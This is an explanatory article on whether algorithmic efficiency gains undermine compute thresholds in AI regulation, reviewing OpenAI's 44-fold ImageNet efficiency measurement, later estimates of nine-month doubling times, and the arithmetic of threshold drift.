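# Algorithmic efficiency gains as an early objection to compute-based AI governance

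## Compute thresholds and the efficiency objection

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence through the chips, data centres and computing time it needs. Its simplest tool is the compute threshold, an amount of computing used in training above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. An early objection to thresholds is that researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with less computing, so a fixed limit will go out of date, perhaps quickly. The strength of this objection depends largely on how fast algorithms improve and what the threshold is for.

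### What a threshold counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would be the car's speed.

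NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore keep roughly 1,000 of these chips busy for a year at full speed, which real training runs do not reach.

Developers first train a model on a very large dataset (pre-training) and then improve it with smaller rounds of further training and other techniques. Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training. When they wrote, the later rounds of training usually took around 1% as much compute, but all post-training improvements together could raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Even an accurate count would therefore not fully reflect what a finished system can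 do.

### Why computing looked governable

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build an AI system. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for compute governance on this difference. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Whoever holds the chips can deny others access to them, and inspectors can count them and look up their speed.

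The supply chain for AI chips is also very narrow. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Sastry and colleagues estimate that about 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for a data centre, so a government could watch these chips closely and leave nearly all other computing alone. Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that about three-quarters of the world's advanced chip-making capacity in 2015 was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China.

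Training compute matters for safety because it is connected with what models can do. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's error on its training task. More compute, used well, gives lower error, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold applies to rich companies but not to university laboratories. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $7 million, at a rental price they call optimistic.

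They recommend using the threshold as a first filter. Crossing it should oblige a developer to notify the government and examine the model, and the results should determine which safety measures follow. The legal thresholds written since 2023, such as the 10^25 FLOP line in the European Union's AI Act, mostly work this way. Some proposals go much further and would prohibit crossing the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and finds four that name figures, with outright prohibitions starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. If an outdated threshold is too high, a filter lets a model through without an examination it should have had, and a ban permits what it was meant to prevent.

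Heim and Koessler also argue that the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts training compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model. They add that this holds for a given model architecture and training algorithm. The efficiency objection starts from that qualification, because architectures and algorithms change.

### Fewer operations and cheaper operations

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz report that training a program to label pictures with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Arguments about thresholds often cite figures like these, but the figures combine two trends that have quite different consequences for a limit written in FLOP.

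Algorithmic efficiency improves as better architectures and training methods reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, also rises as engineers design and manufacture better chips. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that it doubles every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning.

Suppose a capability needs 10^25 FLOP today, at a cost of $7 million, and the compute it needs halves every 16 months. After four years, it needs an eighth as many operations. At the hardware rate just given, each operation also costs slightly more than a quarter as much, so the total cost falls to about $230,000, a thirtieth of the original. Only the eightfold drop in operations affects whether a threshold of 10^25 FLOP still corresponds to that capability. If chips had become cheaper but algorithms had not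 improved, the run would still take 10^25 FLOP and meet the threshold.

Cheaper chips cause a different problem for regulators. More organisations can afford to exceed the threshold, which means more paperwork for small developers and higher supervision costs. Heim and Koessler accept that this may be a reason to raise a threshold, though doing so means accepting more risk. They also note that the EU's AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the grounds for amending its threshold, and suspect that the drafters may have misunderstood the point. The mistake is easy to make, since better hardware and better algorithms both reduce the cost of training a model.

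### The objection as a formula

If algorithmic efficiency doubles at a steady rate, the compute needed for a fixed capability after a time t is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/D)

where C0 is the compute needed at the start and D is the doubling time, the period in which efficiency doubles and the compute needed halves. Everything turns on D. Sixteen months is the figure OpenAI published in 2020, from a 44-fold fall in the computing needed for one ImageNet result. Heim and Pilz give nine months for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, and Pistillo and colleagues report the same figure for language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold fall every year, which amounts to a doubling time of about seven and a half months.

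For a capability that first needs 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives:

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 5.9 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 9 months | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

After four years, the slowest of these rates cuts the requirement to an eighth, and the nine-month rate cuts it to a fortieth. A modest disagreement about doubling times therefore leads to a fivefold disagreement about where the threshold should be.

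The formula is crude. It treats progress as smooth, though a new architecture can bring a large gain all at once. It also uses a single value of D, though the rate may differ between sorting photographs and writing software, and the rate for the ability a government is worried about may differ from both. It describes the best methods known at each date, which a given developer may not have. Published estimates of the rate now vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the sixtyfold rate, the requirement would fall from 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in one year, a larger drop than the nine-month rate produces in four years.

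### Three versions of the objection

The claim that algorithmic progress undermines compute thresholds can mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

A legislature might set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have a worrying capability. Some years later, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could have the same capability but fall below the threshold, so no duty would apply to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that new architectures and training techniques would soon make any fixed threshold outdated, but the white paper still supports thresholds and asks that regulators have the power to revise them quickly.

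That is a sensible response, because a regulator can correct drift by changing the number. A regulator can also prepare for drift by setting the threshold T below C0, which keeps the capability covered for D × log2(C0/T). A tenfold safety margin therefore lasts about four and a half years if D is 16 months and two and a half years if D is nine. In the meantime, however, the law also covers weaker models that nobody was worried about.

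Heim and Koessler regard the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a compute threshold may need to fall. The threshold could fall more slowly if society learns to defend itself against a given capability, or if regulators examine models of a certain size and find them harmless. Drift damages a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability, but it does much less harm to one meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day, because the developers of those models have been using more compute each year, about four times more by Heim and Koessler's figures.

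**(b) Dangerous training becomes too small to detect.** Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rightly treats this as separate from drift, because lowering a threshold accomplishes little if the training happens on a cluster of chips that no authority monitors. He writes that compute-based governance would likely become infeasible at the extreme, where someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

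When such a point would arrive depends on what counts as small. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals, one of which would regulate clusters of 16 or more H100s, NVIDIA's successor to the A100. Sastry and colleagues put the H100's peak speed at 990 trillion operations a second and assume that training achieves 30% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would perform about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. By the formula, a capability that first needed 10^25 FLOP would come within reach of that cluster after about eight years if D is 16 months, four and a half years if D is nine months, and roughly one year at Barnett's highest rate. These estimates are rough, and they assume that so few chips have enough memory for the model and that someone is willing to wait a year for the result.

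They also hold the chip constant, which is too generous. Hardware progress doesn't change the FLOP count of a training run, but it increases how many FLOP a small machine can perform, so the two trends combine under version (b). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored computing must either grow over time or be large from the beginning. That growth has a limit, because monitoring eventually reaches the ordinary computers that compute governance was supposed to leave alone. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance, concede that the combined trends make computing "somewhat less governable" each year.

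**(c) Compute was a poor proxy for risk from the start.** The main statement of this view is computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker asks whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. She finds the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing, and concludes that thresholds as governments have written them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

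Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of a first filter, but they accept much of the premise. Compute is correlated with a model's error, error with its abilities, and abilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so compute is, in their words, "a very crude proxy for risk". Specialised systems show this most clearly. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after training with fewer than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used to train the language model GPT-4. A specialised model of that size built for a harmful purpose would fall below every threshold that governments have adopted for general-purpose models.

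AlphaFold 2 would pose the same problem for a compute threshold even if algorithms had never improved after its release. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency therefore bear on (a) and (b), because the doubling time determines how soon those problems arise. They do not bear directly on (c), so a doubling time of nine months or ten years would not settle whether Hooker is right. The objections still overlap, because rapid progress is one reason the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. Hooker also raises (a) when she warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

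## Retraining old and new image classifiers

The 16-month doubling time comes from an experiment at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained old and new image classifiers until each was as accurate as a well-known one from 2012, and counted the operations each needed. Researchers had usually reported progress as a rise in accuracy, regardless of the computation used. Computer scientists have long compared sorting programs by fixing the result and measuring the work. Applied to classifiers, this method measures the training compute behind a given capability, which is the quantity that matters for a compute threshold.

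The capability measured was labelling photographs. The 2012 network AlexNet set off the wave of interest in neural networks, and researchers were still using its test, ImageNet, at the end of the decade, so there was a long record to measure. The target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. A modern re-implementation of AlexNet achieves that score. AlexNet's creators reported 83.0%, though the original papers did not all test their models in the same way.

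### Counting the operations

Hernandez and Brown calculated the compute for each model as

training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

FLOP per image is the number of floating-point operations needed to pass one image through the network, and it depends on the architecture. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, which for ImageNet is 1.28 million images. The number of epochs is counted until the model matches AlexNet. Every model trained on the same images, so none gained from better data.

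AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations per picture and trained for 90 epochs, which comes to about 8.9 × 10^16 FLOP across the training set. The published total is three times that, 2.7 × 10^17, because training also requires a backward pass over each picture to calculate how the network's settings should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The factor of three applies to every model, so it cancels out of the comparisons.

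OpenAI gives the totals in teraflop/s-days. One teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^16 FLOP, so AlexNet comes to 3.1. (The paper's appendix prints this unit above a column that is really in units of 10^15 FLOP, which is a trap for anyone checking the sums.)

Hernandez and Brown compared 16 architectures. OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper lists those that needed less compute than any before them. The figures for epochs and operations per image come from the paper.

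| Architecture | Date | Epochs needed | Billion operations per picture | Teraflop/s-days | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44 |

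The compute needed to train to AlexNet's level fell 44-fold in seven years. The paper describes this as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, though the two endpoints alone give a doubling time of slightly over 15 months. It compares this with Moore's law in its original form, a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, which would have made a fixed calculation 11 times cheaper over the same period. Algorithms therefore improved faster than chips on this task. The two gains multiply, so training to AlexNet's level became roughly 480 times cheaper, but only the algorithmic gain reduced the number of operations.

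The record-holders reduced training compute in different ways, and smaller networks are only part of the explanation. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, and each epoch took half as much compute. ShuffleNet needed only about four times fewer epochs, but each took five and a half times less compute. GoogLeNet's epochs took more than twice as much compute as AlexNet's, but it needed so few of them that its total was still lower.

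Progress was also less regular than a doubling time suggests. For 31 months after GoogLeNet, none of the architectures in the comparison beat it. Then later architectures set four new records in 25 months. A regulator who reviewed a threshold at the start of 2017 would have found no reason to change it, but by the summer of 2018 the same capability needed a sixth of the compute.

Most of the newer architectures never held the record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute. VGG-11 and a wide version of ResNet-50 needed more compute than AlexNet itself to get there, although both went on to higher accuracy. ResNet-50 needed a little under half as much as AlexNet. The designers of these networks wanted the highest final accuracy and were willing to use more compute to get it. ResNet-50 uses five times as many operations per image as AlexNet, so a full 90-epoch run takes five times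 the compute. A legal threshold set in 2012 at AlexNet's 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP would have missed an EfficientNet trained to AlexNet's level in 2019 with 6 × 10^15 FLOP, but it would still have applied to anyone training ResNet-50 for a full run.

### Where the gains came from

Hernandez and Brown credit five techniques for the efficiency gains, including sparsity, batch normalization and residual connections. Sparsity means leaving out many of the connections inside a network. It was the main inspiration for GoogLeNet, which alone brought a 4.3-fold gain. Batch normalization rescales a network's signals so that training stays stable. Its inventors reported that it cut the compute needed to match an earlier network by a factor of 14. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without it, the model learned nothing. Residual connections let a signal skip layers, and both ShuffleNet and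 EfficientNet use them.

The remaining two concern design. One is matching a network's size to the accuracy wanted from it. When the authors shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, it reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute. The other is architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs in place of a human engineer. EfficientNet's creators attribute much of its performance to architecture search, and it was 1.8 times more efficient than the best ShuffleNet.

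These figures do not break down the 44-fold gain by technique. That would require removing one technique at a time from each successful model while keeping its size constant, and Hernandez and Brown did only a little of this. Otherwise, they relied partly on what each network's inventors had credited, and they warn that inventors have an incentive to stress what is new. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran removal experiments on more recent techniques. They could account for less than a tenfold gain at small scale and found that much of the rest depended on the scale of training.

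Few of the five techniques are specific to photographs, which is a reason to expect comparable gains on other tasks. Hernandez and Brown suspect that efficiency would improve at similar rates on heavily researched tasks, but think the same techniques might bring only small gains on others, such as certain kinds of reasoning.

### How far the 44 can move

The largest judgment call in the experiment was how to schedule the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes after each batch of images. The usual schedule held it constant for 30 epochs and then cut it tenfold. Under that schedule, many of the newer models reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, just after the cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore used a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

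They had a fair reason. Researchers tune a new network for its final accuracy rather than for how early it passes an old milestone, so the standard recipe made the newer models look worse than they were. Still, much of the gain at some points in the series comes from the choice of training schedule. If smoothing improved ShuffleNet v2 by two to four times, its 25-fold gain would have been between 6-fold and 13-fold without it.

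The EfficientNet figure behind the 44-fold gain came from Mingxing Tan, one of the model's creators. Tan supplied points from its learning curve and ran an extra experiment with a shorter warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from a low value. In that experiment, the model needed four epochs. If it had needed five, the gain would have been about 35-fold.

AlexNet's figure is uncertain too. It had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the other 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. The authors calculate that if its creators had stopped after 62, the gain would have been 30-fold. They list this as a limitation and saw no simple way to remove it.

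Lowering the estimated gain from 44-fold to 30-fold changes the doubling time only slightly, because doubling time depends on the logarithm of the gain. Calculated from the endpoints over seven years, the doubling time is 15 months for a 44-fold gain and 17 months for a 30-fold gain. Even if the true gain were only 11-fold, a quarter of the published figure, efficiency would have doubled every two years. A tenfold safety margin would then last nearly seven years instead of about four and a half. That difference matters for a legislature, though the threshold would eventually need revising at either rate.

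Some of the experiment's choices led it to underestimate the efficiency gain. Hernandez and Brown did minimal tuning of the newer models for this target, and more tuning could only have raised their efficiency. They also understood that their version of AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original. And they left out savings from low-precision arithmetic, in which chips do each calculation with fewer digits.

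"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" suggests that its biggest omission is the progress that made AlexNet possible. No earlier system had matched AlexNet's accuracy, so the series starts there and counts AlexNet's own contribution as zero. To show how much this could matter, the paper considers simply scaling up DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo, DeepMind's purpose-built Go program. That could easily have taken at least 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo needed. The paper therefore suggests that its 44-fold estimate may badly understate algorithmic progress in image classification.

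The importance of this omission depends on when regulators set the threshold. If they have already seen a capability and know roughly how much compute it took to train, they need to allow for the later fall in compute, which the experiment measures. If they are trying to anticipate a capability that nobody has built yet, the compute needed could be far below any figure they get by scaling up existing systems.

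The experiment also counts only the compute used in the final training run. Architecture search reduces that amount by using compute beforehand to try out designs, which the factor of 44 leaves out. A developer who copies the finished design skips the search, so counting only the final run is right for copying, but it overstates the gain for the original developer.

The difference in scale is more serious than any of these points. AlexNet's training run used almost 40 million times less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The experiment shows that the compute needed for one well-studied capability fell quickly over seven years, at a scale too small to concern regulators.

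### A higher accuracy, translation and games

Hernandez and Brown looked for similar gains elsewhere and found them, on thinner evidence.

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet at 92.9% | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-b1 | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation, higher quality | GNMT | Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
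| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The ImageNet result at ResNet-50's accuracy was meant to address the worry that the rate might depend on the level of performance chosen. The authors were surprised at how close its doubling time of 17 months was to 16, but this is the least secure number in the paper. The blog post gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of about 23, yet it reports a gain of 10. The appendix shows the calculations for the other tasks but not for this one. A tenfold gain in four years would also mean a doubling about every 14 months, not the 17 in the table. The tenfold gain may well be about right, but it is weak support for a claim that the accuracy level makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later criticised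 the experiment for its sensitivity to that choice.

The most striking result was in translation. OpenAI had estimated that training Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP. Training the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP in 2017, and its creators reported that it matched Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through. The Transformer therefore needed about 61 times less compute to reach the same performance.

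OpenAI lists this Seq2Seq as an ensemble, a group of models that work together on each translation, and counts five times the compute it had earlier estimated for a single model. Part of the 61-fold gain therefore comes from replacing several models with one, which researchers can only do once. The comparison is still legitimate, since the ensemble achieved the score.

The results for the two games deserve less weight. Both cover a short time and come mostly from a single research group improving its own system, whereas the image classifiers came from a large community over seven years. The authors caution that the game figures describe a different regime. In addition, the makers of Dota 2, the video game that OpenAI Five played, changed its rules roughly every two weeks during the original ten months of training. An unknown share of the original compute went into keeping up with these changes,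 while the rerun had to learn only the final version.

Hernandez and Brown argue that, over five years, progress in Go and Dota would need only a further threefold and fivefold gain, respectively, to overtake image classification. The arithmetic is correct, and it suggests that 16 months is not unusually fast for a popular task. However, the table includes only tasks where everyone already agreed that progress had been large.

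### Multiplying two trends

Two years earlier, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) had measured how quickly training runs were growing. Dario Amodei, Hernandez and colleagues estimated the compute used to train well-known systems from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Where they could, they counted operations from the description of the network. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. The two methods agreed to within 10% for AlexNet, and the team aimed for estimates correct to within a factor of two or three.

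OpenAI's post "AI and Compute" found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. At the pre-2012 rate of doubling about every two years, they would have grown sevenfold. Later counts that include more systems put the doubling time after 2012 nearer to six months, so the post's estimate of the growth rate was probably too high. The post also says that compute per model is the number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are", which is close to the premise of a compute threshold.

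AlexNet's training compute is 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP in the 2018 study but 2.7 × 10^17 in the 2020 study. The 2018 count treats a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while the 2020 figures are consistent with counting them as one. The difference doesn't affect the ratios, but a law that specifies a number of FLOP also has to specify how to count them.

Hernandez and Brown combined the two trends into an estimate of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Training runs had grown 300,000-fold by 2018, and ShuffleNet v2, the record-holder that year, was 25 times more efficient than AlexNet, so

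300,000 × 25 = 7,500,000

A team with only the methods of 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times AlexNet's compute to match the largest experiments of 2018. The authors assume the team could use more compute, larger networks, more data and some tuning, but no new ideas.

The authors call this the most speculative part of the paper. The 300,000 figure is for growth from AlexNet to a system that plays Go, while the 25 figure is for image classification. Nobody had measured how much more efficient it became to train a Go program between 2012 and 2018, and no comparable program existed in 2012 to use as a baseline. The authors think 25 is probably too low for these systems, because translation improved faster and because the figure leaves out first-time capabilities. They admit that it could also be too high.

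By this rough estimate, the 7.5-million-fold growth amounts to about 23 doublings, of which 18 came from using more compute and fewer than five from better algorithms. The largest training runs were growing tenfold a year while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.7 a year, so drift does less harm to a threshold meant to pick out the leading models. This pattern continued after 2018. *AI and Compute*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that demand for computing kept growing even as better algorithms let models learn with fewer calculations. The pattern would reverse if developers stopped increasing their training runs while algorithms went on improving.

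### Surprise, and a lesson nobody drew

Most researchers who heard the result found it surprisingly high. In the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez said that AI researchers tended to expect roughly a tenfold gain. He had found a 25-fold gain, which he called a floor.

The Gwern.net newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) called the result "unsurprising" and pointed to similar gains in older optimisation software. It described the result as a measure of "hardware overhang", the idea that existing chips could already do much more if people knew how to program them. This matters for the worry about training runs too small to detect, because an overhang means that chips already sold can support capabilities nobody yet knows how to train on them.

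*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the surprise to a popular belief that AI had advanced mainly by applying more computing to fairly simple algorithms. Its author had often made ordinary programs a hundred times faster by rewriting them and considered a factor of 44 normal. One commenter asked whether hardware accounted for a factor of 11, leaving only four for algorithms. Another replied that Moore's law makes computing cheaper but does not reduce the amount a task needs. The drafters of the AI Act may have missed the same distinction.

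OpenAI wanted governments to put more effort into measuring AI systems. It also repeated a recommendation from its work on the compute trend, that governments should pay for more academic computing so that universities could check and extend companies' work. Hernandez told Koehler, "I want academics to have particle accelerators too." The post adds one policy lesson from the efficiency result itself, that policymakers could use such measurements to judge what it costs to deploy an AI capability and how that cost will change.

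Neither the paper nor the post mentions a legal limit on training compute. The closest they come is the post's comparison with inflation, which suggests that compute in 2012 and compute in 2019 are not equal, much as dollars from different years need adjusting. By that reasoning, a limit written in FLOP would need adjusting too, but OpenAI did not draw that conclusion. Other people later used the experiment as an argument about thresholds.

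The authors also declined to predict whether the trend would continue, but they said that an improvement of only twofold every five years would be a clear sign of a slowdown. OpenAI planned to track progress in a public table, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), where researchers could submit new records for ImageNet and translation. A regulator could in principle have used such a table to decide when to lower a threshold and by how much. But the table was last changed on 1 June 2020, less than a month after the paper appeared, and it contains only the results that OpenAI entered at the start.

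## Estimating efficiency gains from published results

OpenAI's retraining experiment gave a reliable estimate for a handful of networks at one level of accuracy. Another method is to fit an equation to published results. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, did this for ImageNet and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, compared with 16 months in OpenAI's experiment. Most later estimates, including those for language models, either adapt their method or use a simpler one that tracks the model that used the least compute to reach each level of ability.

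### An equation for a decade of classifiers

The dataset records the accuracy, year, number of training images and training compute of over a hundred image classifiers. Few papers reported their compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it by counting operations, much as OpenAI had. They took at most three models from each paper. They left out re-implementations, whose reported accuracy they considered unreliable, and networks found by architecture search. That last rule should exclude EfficientNet, the network behind OpenAI's 44-fold gain, so the two studies share less evidence than one might expect.

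Accuracy here means "top-1" accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model's first guess is right. Leaving out random error, the equation is

accuracy = σ(effective compute) × σ(effective data)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the two parts multiply, a shortage of either compute or data keeps accuracy low however plentiful the other is. With the best-fitting values filled in, the two parts are

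effective compute = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

effective data = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and the number of images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used, and effective compute and effective data are both on a logarithmic scale. When both are large, the error rate is roughly the sum of two terms, one that shrinks as compute grows and one that shrinks as data grows. Scaling laws for language models have the same form.

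The doubling time follows from the first of these lines. A classifier published a year later gains 0.159 without using any more compute. To gain as much without waiting, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. Efficiency therefore doubles in ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years, or eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the equation to many random resamplings of their data. The average doubling time across these was 8.95 months, which is the source of the published figure of nine months.

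They call this kind of progress compute-augmenting because it lets a given amount of compute achieve more. Data-augmenting progress would let a network learn as much from fewer pictures. The equation allows for both, but the yearly gain for data (0.019) is small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the measured progress was therefore compute-augmenting, the kind that most directly weakens a limit written in FLOP.

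Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide the credit for rising accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. Suppose we start with AlexNet and change the year, the compute and the data, one at a time, to those of a later model. The improvement from each change depends on the order in which we make them, so a factor's Shapley value is its average contribution across all six possible orders. Algorithms get 65% of the credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, which was trained on the same images, and compute gets 35%. Algorithms get only 25% for the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the later BiT-L, which used far more data. Epoch AI, which published the work, puts the overall split at roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. These shares explain why accuracy rose, but a regulator can't use them to decide how far to lower a threshold,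 because they depend on how much extra compute developers chose to use.

### Four months or twenty-five

The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. It includes OpenAI's estimate of 16 months, so the two studies are consistent. But across that interval, a threshold with a tenfold safety margin could lose that margin in anywhere from one to seven years. Over four years, the compute needed for a fixed capability could fall by anything from less than fourfold to almost 12,000-fold.

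This evidence is too uncertain for a legislature to responsibly write the nine-month rate into law as an automatic formula. If the true doubling time were 25 months, the formula would set the threshold about eleven times too low after four years. Scheduled reviews are safer, and they should probably be annual given the fast end of the interval.

The interval is wide because Erdil and Besiroglu estimated seven quantities from only about a hundred results, most of them from the later years. The fitting procedure sometimes settled on quite different values that matched the data nearly as well. They assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too little data to detect a changing one, and they warn against concluding that the rate really was constant.

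Another weakness of the method is that it counts any improvement over time as algorithmic progress, and its equation cannot identify which technique was responsible. More data of the same kind would not fix this. Researchers can compare techniques by retraining networks, but the comparison covers only the networks they retrain.

### Does the choice of accuracy level undermine the 44?

Erdil and Besiroglu's main criticism of OpenAI's method is that the estimated efficiency gain depends on the test and accuracy level chosen. Newer designs save little compute when the target is easy, because an old design can also reach it with modest compute. If the target is close to the best current performance, an old design might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it, so nearly all the improvement looks algorithmic.

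Their own equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 6.7 months for 80%, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months for 88%. They conclude that the estimated pace can vary by about a factor of ten depending on the accuracy level.

Almost all of that variation comes from the last step. The best models trained without additional data had reached about 87%, so 88% is at the edge of what anyone had achieved, where the equation is least reliable. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by less than a third. The criticism also doesn't explain most of the difference from OpenAI's estimate. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63% (the body of the paper gives 36.7%, which looks like the model's error rate), and at that level the equation still implies a halving time of seven to eight months, about half of OpenAI's 16 months.

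Erdil and Besiroglu suggest the gap could also arise because retrained old models benefit from modern software libraries and so look better than they were. This explanation is less convincing when efficiency is measured by counting operations, since a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time. The gap may simply reflect different samples of models and a wide margin of error.

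The 44-fold figure is therefore still valid as a measurement of one capability, but the criticism undermines the use of 16 months as a general rate for AI, or even for image classification. It also suggests that this rate is too slow for capabilities near the frontier, which are the ones regulators usually worry about when they set a threshold. Correcting the experiment in this way would strengthen the efficiency objection.

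### Learning from fewer attempts

In 2021, Dorner published a related measurement for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It tracked sample efficiency, which rises as a program needs fewer interactions with a game or simulation to reach a given score. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports Dorner's finding that the sample efficiency of the best programs doubled every 5 to 18 months across Atari games and two collections of simulated physical tasks, depending on the task and the score chosen.

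That range is similar to the ones for image classification, but it does not measure how fast FLOP requirements fall. A program can learn from half as many games by doing more computation on each, for instance by replaying old experience or building an internal model of the game. Dorner credits both kinds of method with some of the progress. Sample efficiency could therefore double while training compute stayed the same or even rose. The result is good evidence that algorithmic progress was also rapid outside image classification, and that the rate depends on the target in other fields too.

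### From text prediction to general ability

The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues applied Erdil and Besiroglu's approach to language models. The team took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and used their error in predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. They started from a scaling law that relates this error to the size of the network and the amount of training text, then let both count for more each year. After trying around 90 versions of the equation, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. The commonly cited threefold yearly fall in required compute comes from this estimate.

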